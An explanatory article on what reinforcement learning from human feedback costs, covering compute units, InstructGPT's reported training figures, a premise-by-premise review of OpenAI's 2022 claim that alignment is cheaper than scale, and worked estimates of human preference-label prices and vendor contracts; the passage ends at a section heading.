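# What RLHF costs: human labels, compute, and whether alignment is cheaper than scale

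## How RLHF works and what has to be paid for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences from these comparisons, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on models that summarise text. OpenAI applied it to a general-purpose language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. The release of ChatGPT later that year made RLHF widely known.

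RLHF requires developers to pay for human labour and computing. In 2022 OpenAI argued that the total cost was small compared with the cost of building the underlying model, and that improving a model's behaviour was therefore a better use of money than making the model bigger. To judge that argument, readers need to know what each step uses, how it is measured, and which larger cost to compare it with.

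### Pretraining

Every model is pretrained before it goes through RLHF. Developers run a very large body of text, mostly from the web, through the model and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) more accurately. This doesn't require labellers, because the right answer is the token that comes next in the text.

A model that has only been pretrained does little more than continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.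 The difference comes from post-training, which covers all training after pretraining and includes RLHF.

### Written demonstrations

The standard recipe has three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which labellers write good answers to a set of prompts and the model trains to imitate them. SFT keeps the next-token prediction objective from pretraining and changes only the data.

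The main expense here is the time people spend writing. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, and assembled roughly 13,000 training examples. The contractors also wrote most of the prompts, because OpenAI needed instructions to start the process and its customers rarely sent any to the original GPT-3.

Staff time is an easily overlooked cost at this stage. To choose labellers, OpenAI's researchers labelled a set of sensitive texts themselves, compared each candidate's labels and rankings with their own, and graded the candidates' trial answers to delicate prompts. After hiring, they onboarded the labellers, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. This stage needs little computing because even a large set of demonstrations is tiny compared with a pretraining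 corpus.

### Comparisons and the reward model

Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, and the next stage relies on this. The model generates several answers to a prompt, and a labeller ranks them. OpenAI showed its labellers four to nine answers at a time. Each task yielded 6 to 36 comparisons, because every pair in a ranking counts as one.

The comparisons train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Training fits these numbers so that the gap between two answers gives the odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other:

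probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other should be preferred about 73% of the time.

Pairs from the same ranking contain much of the same information. When OpenAI shuffled them together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so the researchers had to process each ranking as one unit. A price per comparison can therefore make a dataset seem better value than it is, because 36 pairs from one labeller looking at one prompt are worth much less than 36 separate judgments. Because of cost, most of OpenAI's comparisons had only one labeller, although labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

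Developers usually buy comparisons from specialist vendors. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert says a typical contract runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries; his example of a smaller contract costs around $500,000. The buyer and vendor first agree on long written instructions. The early batches are partly for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of them than of later ones. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

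Comparisons also have to be collected at the right time, because they are most useful when they are on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. The developer must therefore keep a current model running to generate answers and have its training and evaluation software ready before the first delivery. A team that falls behind still has to take the remaining batches, even if they compare outputs from a model it no longer trusts. Demonstrations aren't tied to the current model, so buying them is less urgent.

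### Reinforcement learning against the reward

In the last stage the model practises. It receives a prompt and generates an answer, known as a rollout. The reward model scores the rollout, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this. The quantity that training tries to increase is, in simplified form:

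reward − β × (distance from the SFT model)

The distance measures how far the model's word choices have drifted from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Without the penalty, the model can learn to produce answers that score well but that people would not like.

Nobody labels anything during the reinforcement learning stage. InstructGPT used about 31,000 customer prompts for it, with no human judgments attached. The money goes to computing, which is needed to generate and score the rollouts and to update the model, and to engineering, since reinforcement learning needs far more infrastructure than SFT. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even when training a model with 175 billion, because this saved computing and because it had found that training a larger reward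 model could be unstable.

However, a developer may have to pay for labelling more than once. After the model improves, the old comparisons cover answers it no longer gives, so the developer may collect new ones, train a new reward model and repeat the reinforcement learning. Meta documented five such rounds for Llama 2. Post-training now also includes stages other than RLHF, notably verifiable-reward RL, in which an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer, supplies the score. A recent figure for "post-training" may therefore cover much more than human feedback.

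### Adding up the bill

The costs of all the stages fit into one identity:

total = labels + training compute + generation compute + staff and tooling + evaluation

The terms need fixed boundaries, or the same dollar can turn up twice.

- Labels are payments for prompts, demonstrations and comparisons, including the vendor's margin.
- Training compute is the computing that changes a model's parameters, whether in SFT, in reward modelling or in reinforcement learning.
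- Generation compute is the computing that produces and scores answers, both those that labellers compare and the rollouts.
- Staff and tooling covers researchers, engineers, labelling interfaces and training code.
- Evaluation covers automatic tests and the human ratings that developers use to measure a model. OpenAI's main test of InstructGPT was labeller preference, so part of this term is itself a labelling bill.

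Evaluation adds significantly to the cost of training. When the Allen Institute for AI trained its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, it ran SFT at four learning rates (the size of each parameter adjustment) for 36 hours. It then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging models and confirming which version to keep.

The cost also depends on how much of the project is counted. A team can count only the runs that led directly to the released model, or it can include all the attempts that taught it how to set up those runs. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times as much compute as the final few runs. The Tülu 3 team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on a small version of the model before it had a final one. A developer who copies a published recipe can avoid much of this cost.

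### Units of computing

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data defines it as one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers (the format in which computers store decimals). FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations per second, rather than the total amount of work.

Training runs involve so many operations that OpenAI's early papers used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), an OpenAI analysis of training runs, compared it to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time.

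Cloud companies charge by the GPU-hour, which is one specialised chip used for one hour. Four runs on 256 chips each for 36 hours, as in the Olmo 3 example, come to 36,864 GPU-hours. Converting operations into GPU-hours requires an assumption about utilization, the share of a chip's top speed actually reached. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the Nvidia H800 chip, which peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At full speed, the chip would need about 24 hours for one petaflop/s-day. At 25% utilization, the middle of the report's assumed range for pretraining and SFT, it needs about 97 hours. Epoch AI gives $2 an hour as the general rate for the H100, which has the same peak speed, and at that price a petaflop/s-day costs about $194.

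Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because generating text leaves more of a chip idle than training on text does. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, the same petaflop/s-day takes 243 GPU-hours and costs about $485. Comparing operations therefore makes RLHF look cheaper relative to pretraining than comparing dollars does. These conversions are approximate. When OpenAI estimated the compute used for other people's models, it aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

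### Three denominators

"RLHF is a small part of the cost" means little until one knows what cost. Published comparisons use at least three totals.

The final training run is the one that produces the released model. As Denain and Wu use the term, it includes pretraining and post-training but not the experiments that came before.

R&D compute is all the computing used to develop models, including trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, failed or unreleased models, and the final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The margins of error are wide, and a single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, but all three companies spent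 most of their R&D compute money on work other than final runs.

The whole development budget includes R&D compute plus other costs, such as salaries, human data and software. It should exclude the cost of serving customers, which is hard to separate out in company accounts. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 lists compute as the company's biggest expense, at $8.95 billion for the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. About $2.4 billion of that went on running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, but the company does not disclose how it splits the spending.

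RLHF's share of compute can change tenfold depending on the denominator. If RLHF uses 5% of the compute of a final training run, and final runs use 10% of R&D compute, then the same RLHF run uses 0.5% of R&D compute. The opposite error is to count every RLHF experiment but only the final pretraining run. A fair comparison includes experiments on both sides or neither.

### What "alignment" means, and what it can cost

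The literature on RLHF costs generally uses "alignment" in a modest sense. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* defines an aligned model as one that acts as the user intends. This includes what the user asks for and what they presumably also want, such as a truthful answer. In practice, the paper uses the criteria of Askell and colleagues (2021), who call a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless.

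These aims can conflict. OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The labellers also had to guess what customers meant by their prompts. OpenAI therefore claims only to have aligned its models to the preferences of a particular group, mostly its labellers and researchers. Alignment can also have broader meanings. Gabriel (2020) distinguishes aligning a system to instructions from aligning it to intentions, revealed or ideal preferences, interests and values. Any price put on OpenAI's work covers only alignment to that group's preferences.

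An "alignment tax" is anything extra that developers must spend or give up to align a model. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, describes three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability on some task compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

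The cost identity above measures only the development tax. A model that gets worse at translation or reaches customers nine months late (roughly how long Leike says the pipeline took for GPT-3) can cost its developer a great deal without adding to the labelling or computing bill.

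## The 2022 argument that alignment is cheaper than scale

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the service through which outside developers use its models. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), reported that the extra training used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining. Five weeks later, the preprint *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* set out the full case for spending on alignment before scale, based on what RLHF cost and how much people liked the result. OpenAI had made a similar comparison two years earlier, on a single task.

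### The precedent in summarization

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on summaries the posters had written, then applied RLHF using 64,832 comparisons.

Those comparisons took labellers thousands of hours, and OpenAI paid them by the hour. Before comparing two summaries, a labeller wrote down what each one seemed to mean without having seen the post, to expose ambiguities. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. The researchers listed the time and cost as a limitation of the work.

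Labellers then compared each model's summaries with the posters' own. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised fine-tuning. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which accounts for about a third of the gap between the RLHF and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters. With length held constant, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

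The supervised models learned from whatever Reddit users had happened to write, while the RLHF models also benefited from trained, paid labellers. A fair test would have spent the same labeller hours on writing excellent summaries and fine-tuned a model on those. Stiennon and colleagues considered this but ruled it out as too expensive, so their experiment can't separate the value of RLHF from the value of paying for better data.

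It gives some idea of what extra spending would achieve. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. Taking the majority view of three labellers instead of one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% but took three times the labour, and the team mostly used single labels.

### What went into InstructGPT

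InstructGPT extended the method from one task to nearly any prompt customers wrote. The table shows the training data for each stage and the compute OpenAI reported for its largest model, which had 175 billion parameters.

| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Human work per prompt | Computing (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | One written answer | 4.9 |
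| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | None | 60 |

The roughly 13,000 demonstrations required less writing than one might expect. OpenAI built several training examples from a single labeller-written instruction by changing its sample questions and answers. The demonstrated answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for labellers' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. All the demonstrations, including those set aside for validation, total about 620,000 tokens, compared with the roughly 300 billion used to train GPT-3.

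The rankings were a larger task. The 33,207 prompts each produced 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before OpenAI dropped the ties.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model generated 256,000 rollouts, so it saw each prompt about eight times. OpenAI also mixed in eight examples of pretraining text for every rollout to keep scores on standard benchmarks from falling. Processing this text may have used most of the compute. If every example filled the model's context window of about 2,000 tokens, the model processed about 4.2 billion tokens of pretraining text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 51 of the 60 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown, and shorter examples would lower the figure.

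Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives the ratio behind the whole argument:

(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 = 0.0178, or about 1.8%

SFT alone comes to 0.13% and reinforcement learning to 1.6%. Adding them is slightly artificial, because the reinforcement learning started from a separate SFT run, with two passes over the demonstrations instead of 16. The sum also omits the reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and made one pass over its data, and would add well under one petaflop/s-day. OpenAI trained the models that customers used on the same human data as the models in the paper, but by a slightly different method.

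### What the labellers preferred

OpenAI ran its main test on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time (±3 points).

GPT-3 did better with a few-shot prompt, a prefix containing examples of the desired behaviour. Two of the researchers each spent an hour trying out prefixes, and the one with the highest reward model score was used. The large InstructGPT beat the prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, give or take 4 points, and the small InstructGPT still beat the large GPT-3.

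The prefix was a very inexpensive form of alignment that took two hours to write. Under the formula that links preferences to rewards, InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.73 points, and its 71% win rate against GPT-3 with the prefix corresponds to a gap of 0.90. If labellers' choices follow that formula, the prefix closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Comparing RLHF with GPT-3 without a prefix therefore overstates its advantage over the best inexpensive alternative.

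SFT narrowed the gap further. Labellers ranked the models trained only on demonstrations above GPT-3 with the prefix and below the models trained with reinforcement learning. The headline comparison is between a small model with every stage of fine-tuning and a large one with none, so some of the gain credited to RLHF came from SFT, which used less than a tenth as much computing as reinforcement learning.

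The choice of data made a large difference. OpenAI also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two free public collections of language tasks written as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Both models did worse than the GPT-3 fine-tuned on about 13,000 demonstrations, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers thought the public collections contained the wrong tasks. Such datasets mostly consist of tasks that a program can mark, like classification, while 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

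Results on other measures were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. When told to be offensive, they were more toxic than GPT-3. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

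### The argument, premise by premise

The case in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* has two stated premises, and it needs two more to reach its conclusion:

1. RLHF costs little compared with pretraining.
2. RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did.
3. A hundredfold increase in size costs much more than RLHF (unstated).
4. Further spending on RLHF would bring returns comparable to those of the spending so far (unstated).

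*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* concludes that increasing investment in aligning existing models is more cost-effective than training larger ones. The researchers said this held "right now" and "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution". The conference version keeps the first limit but omits the second, so readers who know only that version have seen a broader claim.

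Arithmetic supports the third premise. Pretraining on 300 billion tokens of text takes about 27 petaflop/s-days for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 3,640 for one with 175 billion.

The fourth premise has much less evidence behind it. Whether to increase investment depends on what additional spending would achieve, but OpenAI had measured only the results of its initial spending. Those early gains may have been the easy ones, because GPT-3 had never been trained to follow instructions. The summarization work also suggests that extra labels bring slow returns, since each doubling improved the reward model by only about 1%. The words "right now" allow for this by limiting the claim to early 2022, when developers had spent a great deal on scale and very little on human feedback.

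The evidence also has a gap for a developer that already owns a model the size of GPT-3. OpenAI compared models of 1.3 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how users would have rated a model another hundred times larger, with 17.5 trillion.

The restriction to customers' tasks also matters. Writing of various kinds made up 45.6% of the prompts that labellers categorised, open questions 12.4% and brainstorming 11.2%. More than 96% of the data was in English. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the company's own contacts. GPT-3 was often capable of doing what these people asked but did not reliably do it, and RLHF is well suited to correcting that. It is unclear whether the argument extends to harder tasks.

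### Pretraining as a precondition

RLHF needs a pretrained model to work on, so a developer can't buy it instead of pretraining. OpenAI described the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts. It said RLHF could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining. The small amount of training that made RLHF cheap also limited what it could add, so its value depends on the abilities the model gained in pretraining.

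This objection weakens the slogan more than the calculation behind it. Pretraining the small model took 27 petaflop/s-days. Adding the entire 64.9 that OpenAI used to fine-tune the large one, a generous allowance for the small model's fine-tuning, brings the total to 92, about 2.5% of what GPT-3 needed. With that much compute, a developer could still have obtained the answers that labellers preferred on customers' tasks. The small model is also much cheaper to run.

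The objection does undermine the idea that developers must choose between alignment and scale. In the summarization experiments, the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model clearly beat the 1.3-billion-parameter one, so human feedback worked better with a larger model. A developer dividing a budget between the two needs to know the best mixture, but OpenAI's comparison covered only one mixture and a model with no alignment training.

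On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, the InstructGPT models generally gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which is the basis for the claim about a hundredfold difference. Labellers preferred its answers, but it did slightly worse on this test than a GPT-3 of the same size. The 21% rate for made-up information can't be used to judge the small model, because OpenAI averaged that result over all three model sizes.

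The other models' gains on TruthfulQA were smaller than they first seemed. The preprint's introduction said they gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Two of the benchmark's creators, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, pointed out that the automatic scoring overstated the improvement. The conference version says only "more often", and the researchers called the gains on human ratings small but significant.

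### Who did the judging

The second premise concerns helpfulness to users, but the ratings came from labellers, who had to guess what customers wanted. These labellers worked for the same company as the people whose preferences had trained the reward model and came from the same pool, so a model trained to please that group would be expected to score well with them.

OpenAI tested whether its models had merely learned the tastes of particular labellers by hiring a second set who had produced no training data. The new labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first set. In another experiment, the team divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. Both results are good evidence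 that the models had not just learned individual tastes.

These results are weaker evidence about users in general. The second set of labellers came from the same vendors as the first but did not take the screening test. Of the 19 training labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Anything the vendors' workers had in common, such as a liking for thorough or cautious answers, would have influenced both the training and the evaluation. OpenAI suspected such an effect when its models hedged even on simple questions, because it had told labellers to reward modesty about uncertain facts.

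The test prompts could also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. The researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike says that most of OpenAI's customers prefer InstructGPT to base models of similar size, but he gives no figures. This preference supports the claim that RLHF helps users. Because the comparison holds size constant, it can't show that RLHF helps them more than a hundredfold increase in scale.

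### What the 1.8% leaves out

The 1.8% covers only the computing for the final training runs. It leaves out the labellers' pay, the researchers' salaries, the software and every run that did not lead to the finished model. The preprint describes the cost of collecting data and of all training runs, including experiments, as "a fraction" of what GPT-3 cost, but gives no figure. The conference version omits that sentence. In the checklist that the conference required, OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had reported the total computing used, and "No" again for labellers' hourly wages and total pay.

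The total of 64.9 petaflop/s-days excludes the additional experiments described in the technical appendix. OpenAI tried five learning rates when fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter model on demonstrations. If each trial was a full run, that stage took 24.5 petaflop/s-days instead of 4.9. The team also searched for the right number of passes over the data, compared three learning rates for the model that went into reinforcement learning, and trained the FLAN and T0 models several times at full size.

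The 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3 also exclude experiments and staff, so the ratio is a fair comparison of compute. It is misleading as a measure of the cost of alignment.

### Leike's estimate, in dollars

Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, though he calls this estimate "pretty rough". It covers all development costs, including the RLHF software and hiring and managing labellers.

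Dollar figures make the gap between 1.8% and 5 to 20% easier to see. One published estimate puts the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at $12 million (90% interval: $5 million to $33 million) and that of the whole project, including trial and error, at $49 million ($15 million to $130 million). The second figure assumes that a whole project uses two to five times as much computing as its final run. The 1.8% applies to the first figure. Leike's percentages refer to development as a whole, so they apply to the second, which is somewhat low because it omits salaries.

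| Measure | Low end of interval | Central estimate | High end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final InstructGPT runs (1.8% of GPT-3's final run) | $89,000 | $214,000 | $588,000 |
| Leike's lower guess (5% of GPT-3's development) | $750,000 | $2.5 million | $6.5 million |
| Leike's upper guess (20% of GPT-3's development) | $3 million | $9.8 million | $26 million |

At the central estimates, Leike's range is 11 to 46 times the cost of the final runs. A factor of about four comes from the denominator, because he compares InstructGPT with the entire GPT-3 project rather than just its final run. The remaining factor of 3 to 11 comes from the numerator, because he includes people, labels and experiments.

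Salaries alone could explain much of it. The paper has 20 authors, and the work took about nine months. If this amounted to ten people working full time, at an assumed $400,000 a year each including overheads, the wage bill would have been $3 million. That is 14 times the cost of computing for the final runs and already within Leike's range.

Even if each of the 60 petaflop/s-days of reinforcement learning cost two and a half times as much as in pretraining, the final runs would cost about $510,000, only a fifth of Leike's lower guess.

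The 2022 argument holds for a model as large as GPT-3 even if RLHF costs 20% as much as building the model. A developer who already had such a model could add RLHF for that amount, while a model 100 times larger would have cost many times as much as the original. The first premise can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the comparison. The argument is weaker on the breadth of its second premise and the returns on further spending.

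The wider figure matters much more for small models. Leike thinks most of the development cost does not depend on model size, and that aligning a model ten times smaller or larger would have taken similar effort. He adds that, in practice, developers tend to put larger teams on more expensive models. Pretraining a model with 1.3 billion parameters costs about $89,000 at the same price per operation as GPT-3. If his point holds for models that small, a developer starting from nothing would have spent between 28 and 110 times as much on alignment as on pretraining.

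The small InstructGPT would still have cost roughly 5 to 20 times less to develop than GPT-3. The factor is 135 if only pretraining compute is counted. A developer can recover some of the difference by reusing the code and human data for later models, as OpenAI did.

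## What human labels cost

OpenAI disclosed how many labels went into InstructGPT but not what it paid for them, and few developers have disclosed more since. But we can estimate the price of a comparison from the time it takes, the labeler's wage and the share of the work that the buyer keeps.

### The price of one usable comparison

A developer that buys comparisons pays for labellers' time, for the company that finds and supervises them, and for judgments that it later throws away. One formula covers all of this:

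price per usable comparison = (minutes ÷ 60) × hourly pay × (1 + overhead) × judgments per comparison ÷ usable share

The minutes cover the whole task, from reading the prompt and the answers to choosing between them and completing any other questions on the screen. Overhead is the vendor's margin plus the cost of quality control, such as training labellers and checking samples of their work. The usable share is the fraction of delivered comparisons that pass the buyer's checks and go into training.

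Suppose a developer wants 100,000 usable comparisons. Each takes five minutes, labellers earn $30 an hour, overhead is 50%, one person judges each pair, and 80% of the comparisons are usable. Each comparison costs $2.50 in wages, or $3.75 with overhead. To get 100,000 usable ones, the developer has to buy 125,000, which cost $468,750, or about $4.69 per usable comparison. The work takes about 10,400 hours. A vendor that had to deliver it in six weeks would need 87 people working 20 hours a week.

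These inputs are round numbers, not market rates. Changing them one at a time gives an idea of which matter most.

| Change to the example | Price per usable comparison | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.69 | $469,000 |
| 2 minutes each | $1.88 | $188,000 |
| 15 minutes each | $14.06 | $1.41 million |
| Pay of $100 an hour | $15.63 | $1.56 million |
| Overhead of 100% | $6.25 | $625,000 |
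| Half of the work usable | $7.50 | $750,000 |
| Three judgments per comparison | $14.06 | $1.41 million |

The factors multiply, so an expert who earns $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes raises the price to $46.88, ten times the original figure.

Lambert, who was then buying preference data for the AI company Hugging Face, said in a July 2023 episode of the podcast Latent Space that each extra question on the labelling screen makes the task longer and so raises the cost. In the example, one more minute per task adds 94 cents to the price of a usable comparison, or $94,000 to the total.

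### Rankings, disagreements and near ties

Ranking several answers at once appears to save money, because a ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, or 36 for nine answers. If a labeller needs two and a half minutes per answer, ranking nine takes 22.5 minutes and costs $21.09 under the same assumptions. That is 59 cents a pair, an eighth of the price of a separate comparison.

That saving is overstated, because once a labeller has ranked nine answers, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. Dividing the cost of the ranking by eight gives $2.64 per comparison, which is 44% below $4.69, not 88%. Ranking also means that the same labelling budget covers fewer prompts. Meta asked labellers to choose between just two answers for its Llama 2 chat models, mainly to get a wider variety of prompts, according to the paper *Llama 2* (2023).

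Disagreement between labellers is harder to deal with. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Assume that every pair has a better answer and that each labeller independently picks it with probability p. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, so p ≈ 0.84

On that assumption, about 16% of labels are wrong. With p = 0.84, a majority of three labellers is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 93%, so tripling the labour cuts the error rate to about 7%.

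The assumption is crude, since people can disagree about taste without either being wrong, but it fits the summarization experiments fairly well. If the researchers made mistakes as often as the labellers did, the same arithmetic says agreement should rise from 72% for single labellers to 78% for a majority of three. Stiennon and colleagues found 77%.

A buyer can get the same majority label for less by hiring a third labeller only when the first two disagree, because a third vote can't change the majority when they agree. With 73% agreement, this takes 2.27 judgments per pair instead of three and lowers the price from $14.06 to $10.64. The buyer could instead spend the money on new pairs. At the rate measured for summaries, tripling the number of comparisons would add about 1.7 percentage points to the reward model's accuracy.

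Many disputes involve answers of nearly equal quality. Those pairs are poor value, because they take at least as long to judge as clear cases and a reward model has more trouble predicting the labeller's choice. Meta's labellers recorded whether the better answer was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. On helpfulness data, Meta's reward model predicted their choice 80.7% of the time when the answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% when it was negligibly better, where guessing would get 50%.

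Some developers discard comparisons in which the labeller only slightly prefers one answer. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and use training data, reports that for its 2022 work Anthropic kept only comparisons in which the labeller expressed more than the weakest available preference. This filter reduces the share of labels that can be used. Answers also become harder to tell apart as a project goes on. According to Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a post in Lambert's newsletter, the gap in quality between the two answers shrank over successive batches of Meta's data. The later labels cost as much as the early ones but separated the answers less clearly.

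In 18% of Meta's safety comparisons, the labeller preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one. Both answers were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. At $4.69 a comparison, each pair that contrasted safe with unsafe behaviour would have cost $26. The other pairs still helped train the reward model to predict which of two safe, or two unsafe, answers people preferred.

### Labels that go out of date

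The formula gives the price of one set of comparisons, but a project like Llama 2 needs a new set for each round of training. Suppose the developer in the example needs 100,000 comparisons for each of five rounds. Buying them all new costs $2.34 million. If older data can supply half of what each later round needs, the developer buys only 300,000 comparisons and pays $1.41 million. The cost of RLHF therefore depends heavily on how fast labels lose value. This is not well documented, as Lambert says of on-policy data in general.

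Old comparisons keep some value. Meta trained its final helpfulness reward model on all the helpfulness data it had collected, including the early batches. It also mixed in public datasets made with other companies' models and saw no harm from them. Meta had used those datasets to train its first reward models while it waited for its own labels.

Ageing makes comparisons hard to resell. Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* (2024) considers a company that buys $20 million of preference data and sells it to one customer after another. The new customers' models would give different answers from those in the dataset. The company could generate fresh answers to the old prompts, but they would have no human preference labels. Buyers may also insist that the vendor not sell their prompts to competitors. Each developer therefore pays the full price of its own comparisons, whereas a software vendor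 could spread its costs over thousands of customers.

### Buying from a vendor

Lambert's small contract of about $500,000 buys roughly 133,000 delivered comparisons at $3.75 each, or 22,000 a week for six weeks. If the buyer keeps half of the first two weekly batches and 90% of the other four, it gets about 102,000 usable comparisons at $4.89 each.

Vendors can limit this waste by starting with small batches. On Latent Space, Lambert described batches that grow as buyer and vendor compare samples and correct the instructions. If the first two batches contain 5% and 10% of the data instead of a sixth each, the same contract produces 112,000 usable comparisons, and the price per usable comparison falls to $4.46.

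A buyer who isn't ready can lose far more than that. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* describes the first time Lambert's team at Hugging Face bought preference data. The team hoped to see the data improve its model by the fourth or fifth week. If the batches are equal, two-thirds of the data has arrived by the end of week four. The team didn't have enough experience with RLHF to get meaningful gains on its tests, and the deliveries continued anyway.

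Vendors have trouble finding enough qualified people, so they give priority to customers with big budgets or famous brands, and a newcomer may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer. Buyers have to book work in mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and they can't always postpone it if their model is late. Lambert says some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data, so small developers can't share the expense by releasing what they bought.

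Switching vendors adds to the cost of labels. Meta found that data from different vendors could lead to markedly different model performance, so a buyer has to check and correct data again with each new supplier. Buyers may still have to switch. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that after Meta's deal with Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, several AI labs mostly stopped buying from Scale so that Meta could not see which data they wanted most.

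A developer can instead hire labellers directly, as Google has done for some of its work. This avoids the vendor's margin, but the developer then has to recruit, train and supervise the labellers. If hiring directly cut the overhead in the example from 50% to 25%, it would save $78,000 on 100,000 comparisons, which might not pay for one experienced manager. On 1.4 million comparisons, it would save about $1.1 million.

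### Llama 2's million comparisons

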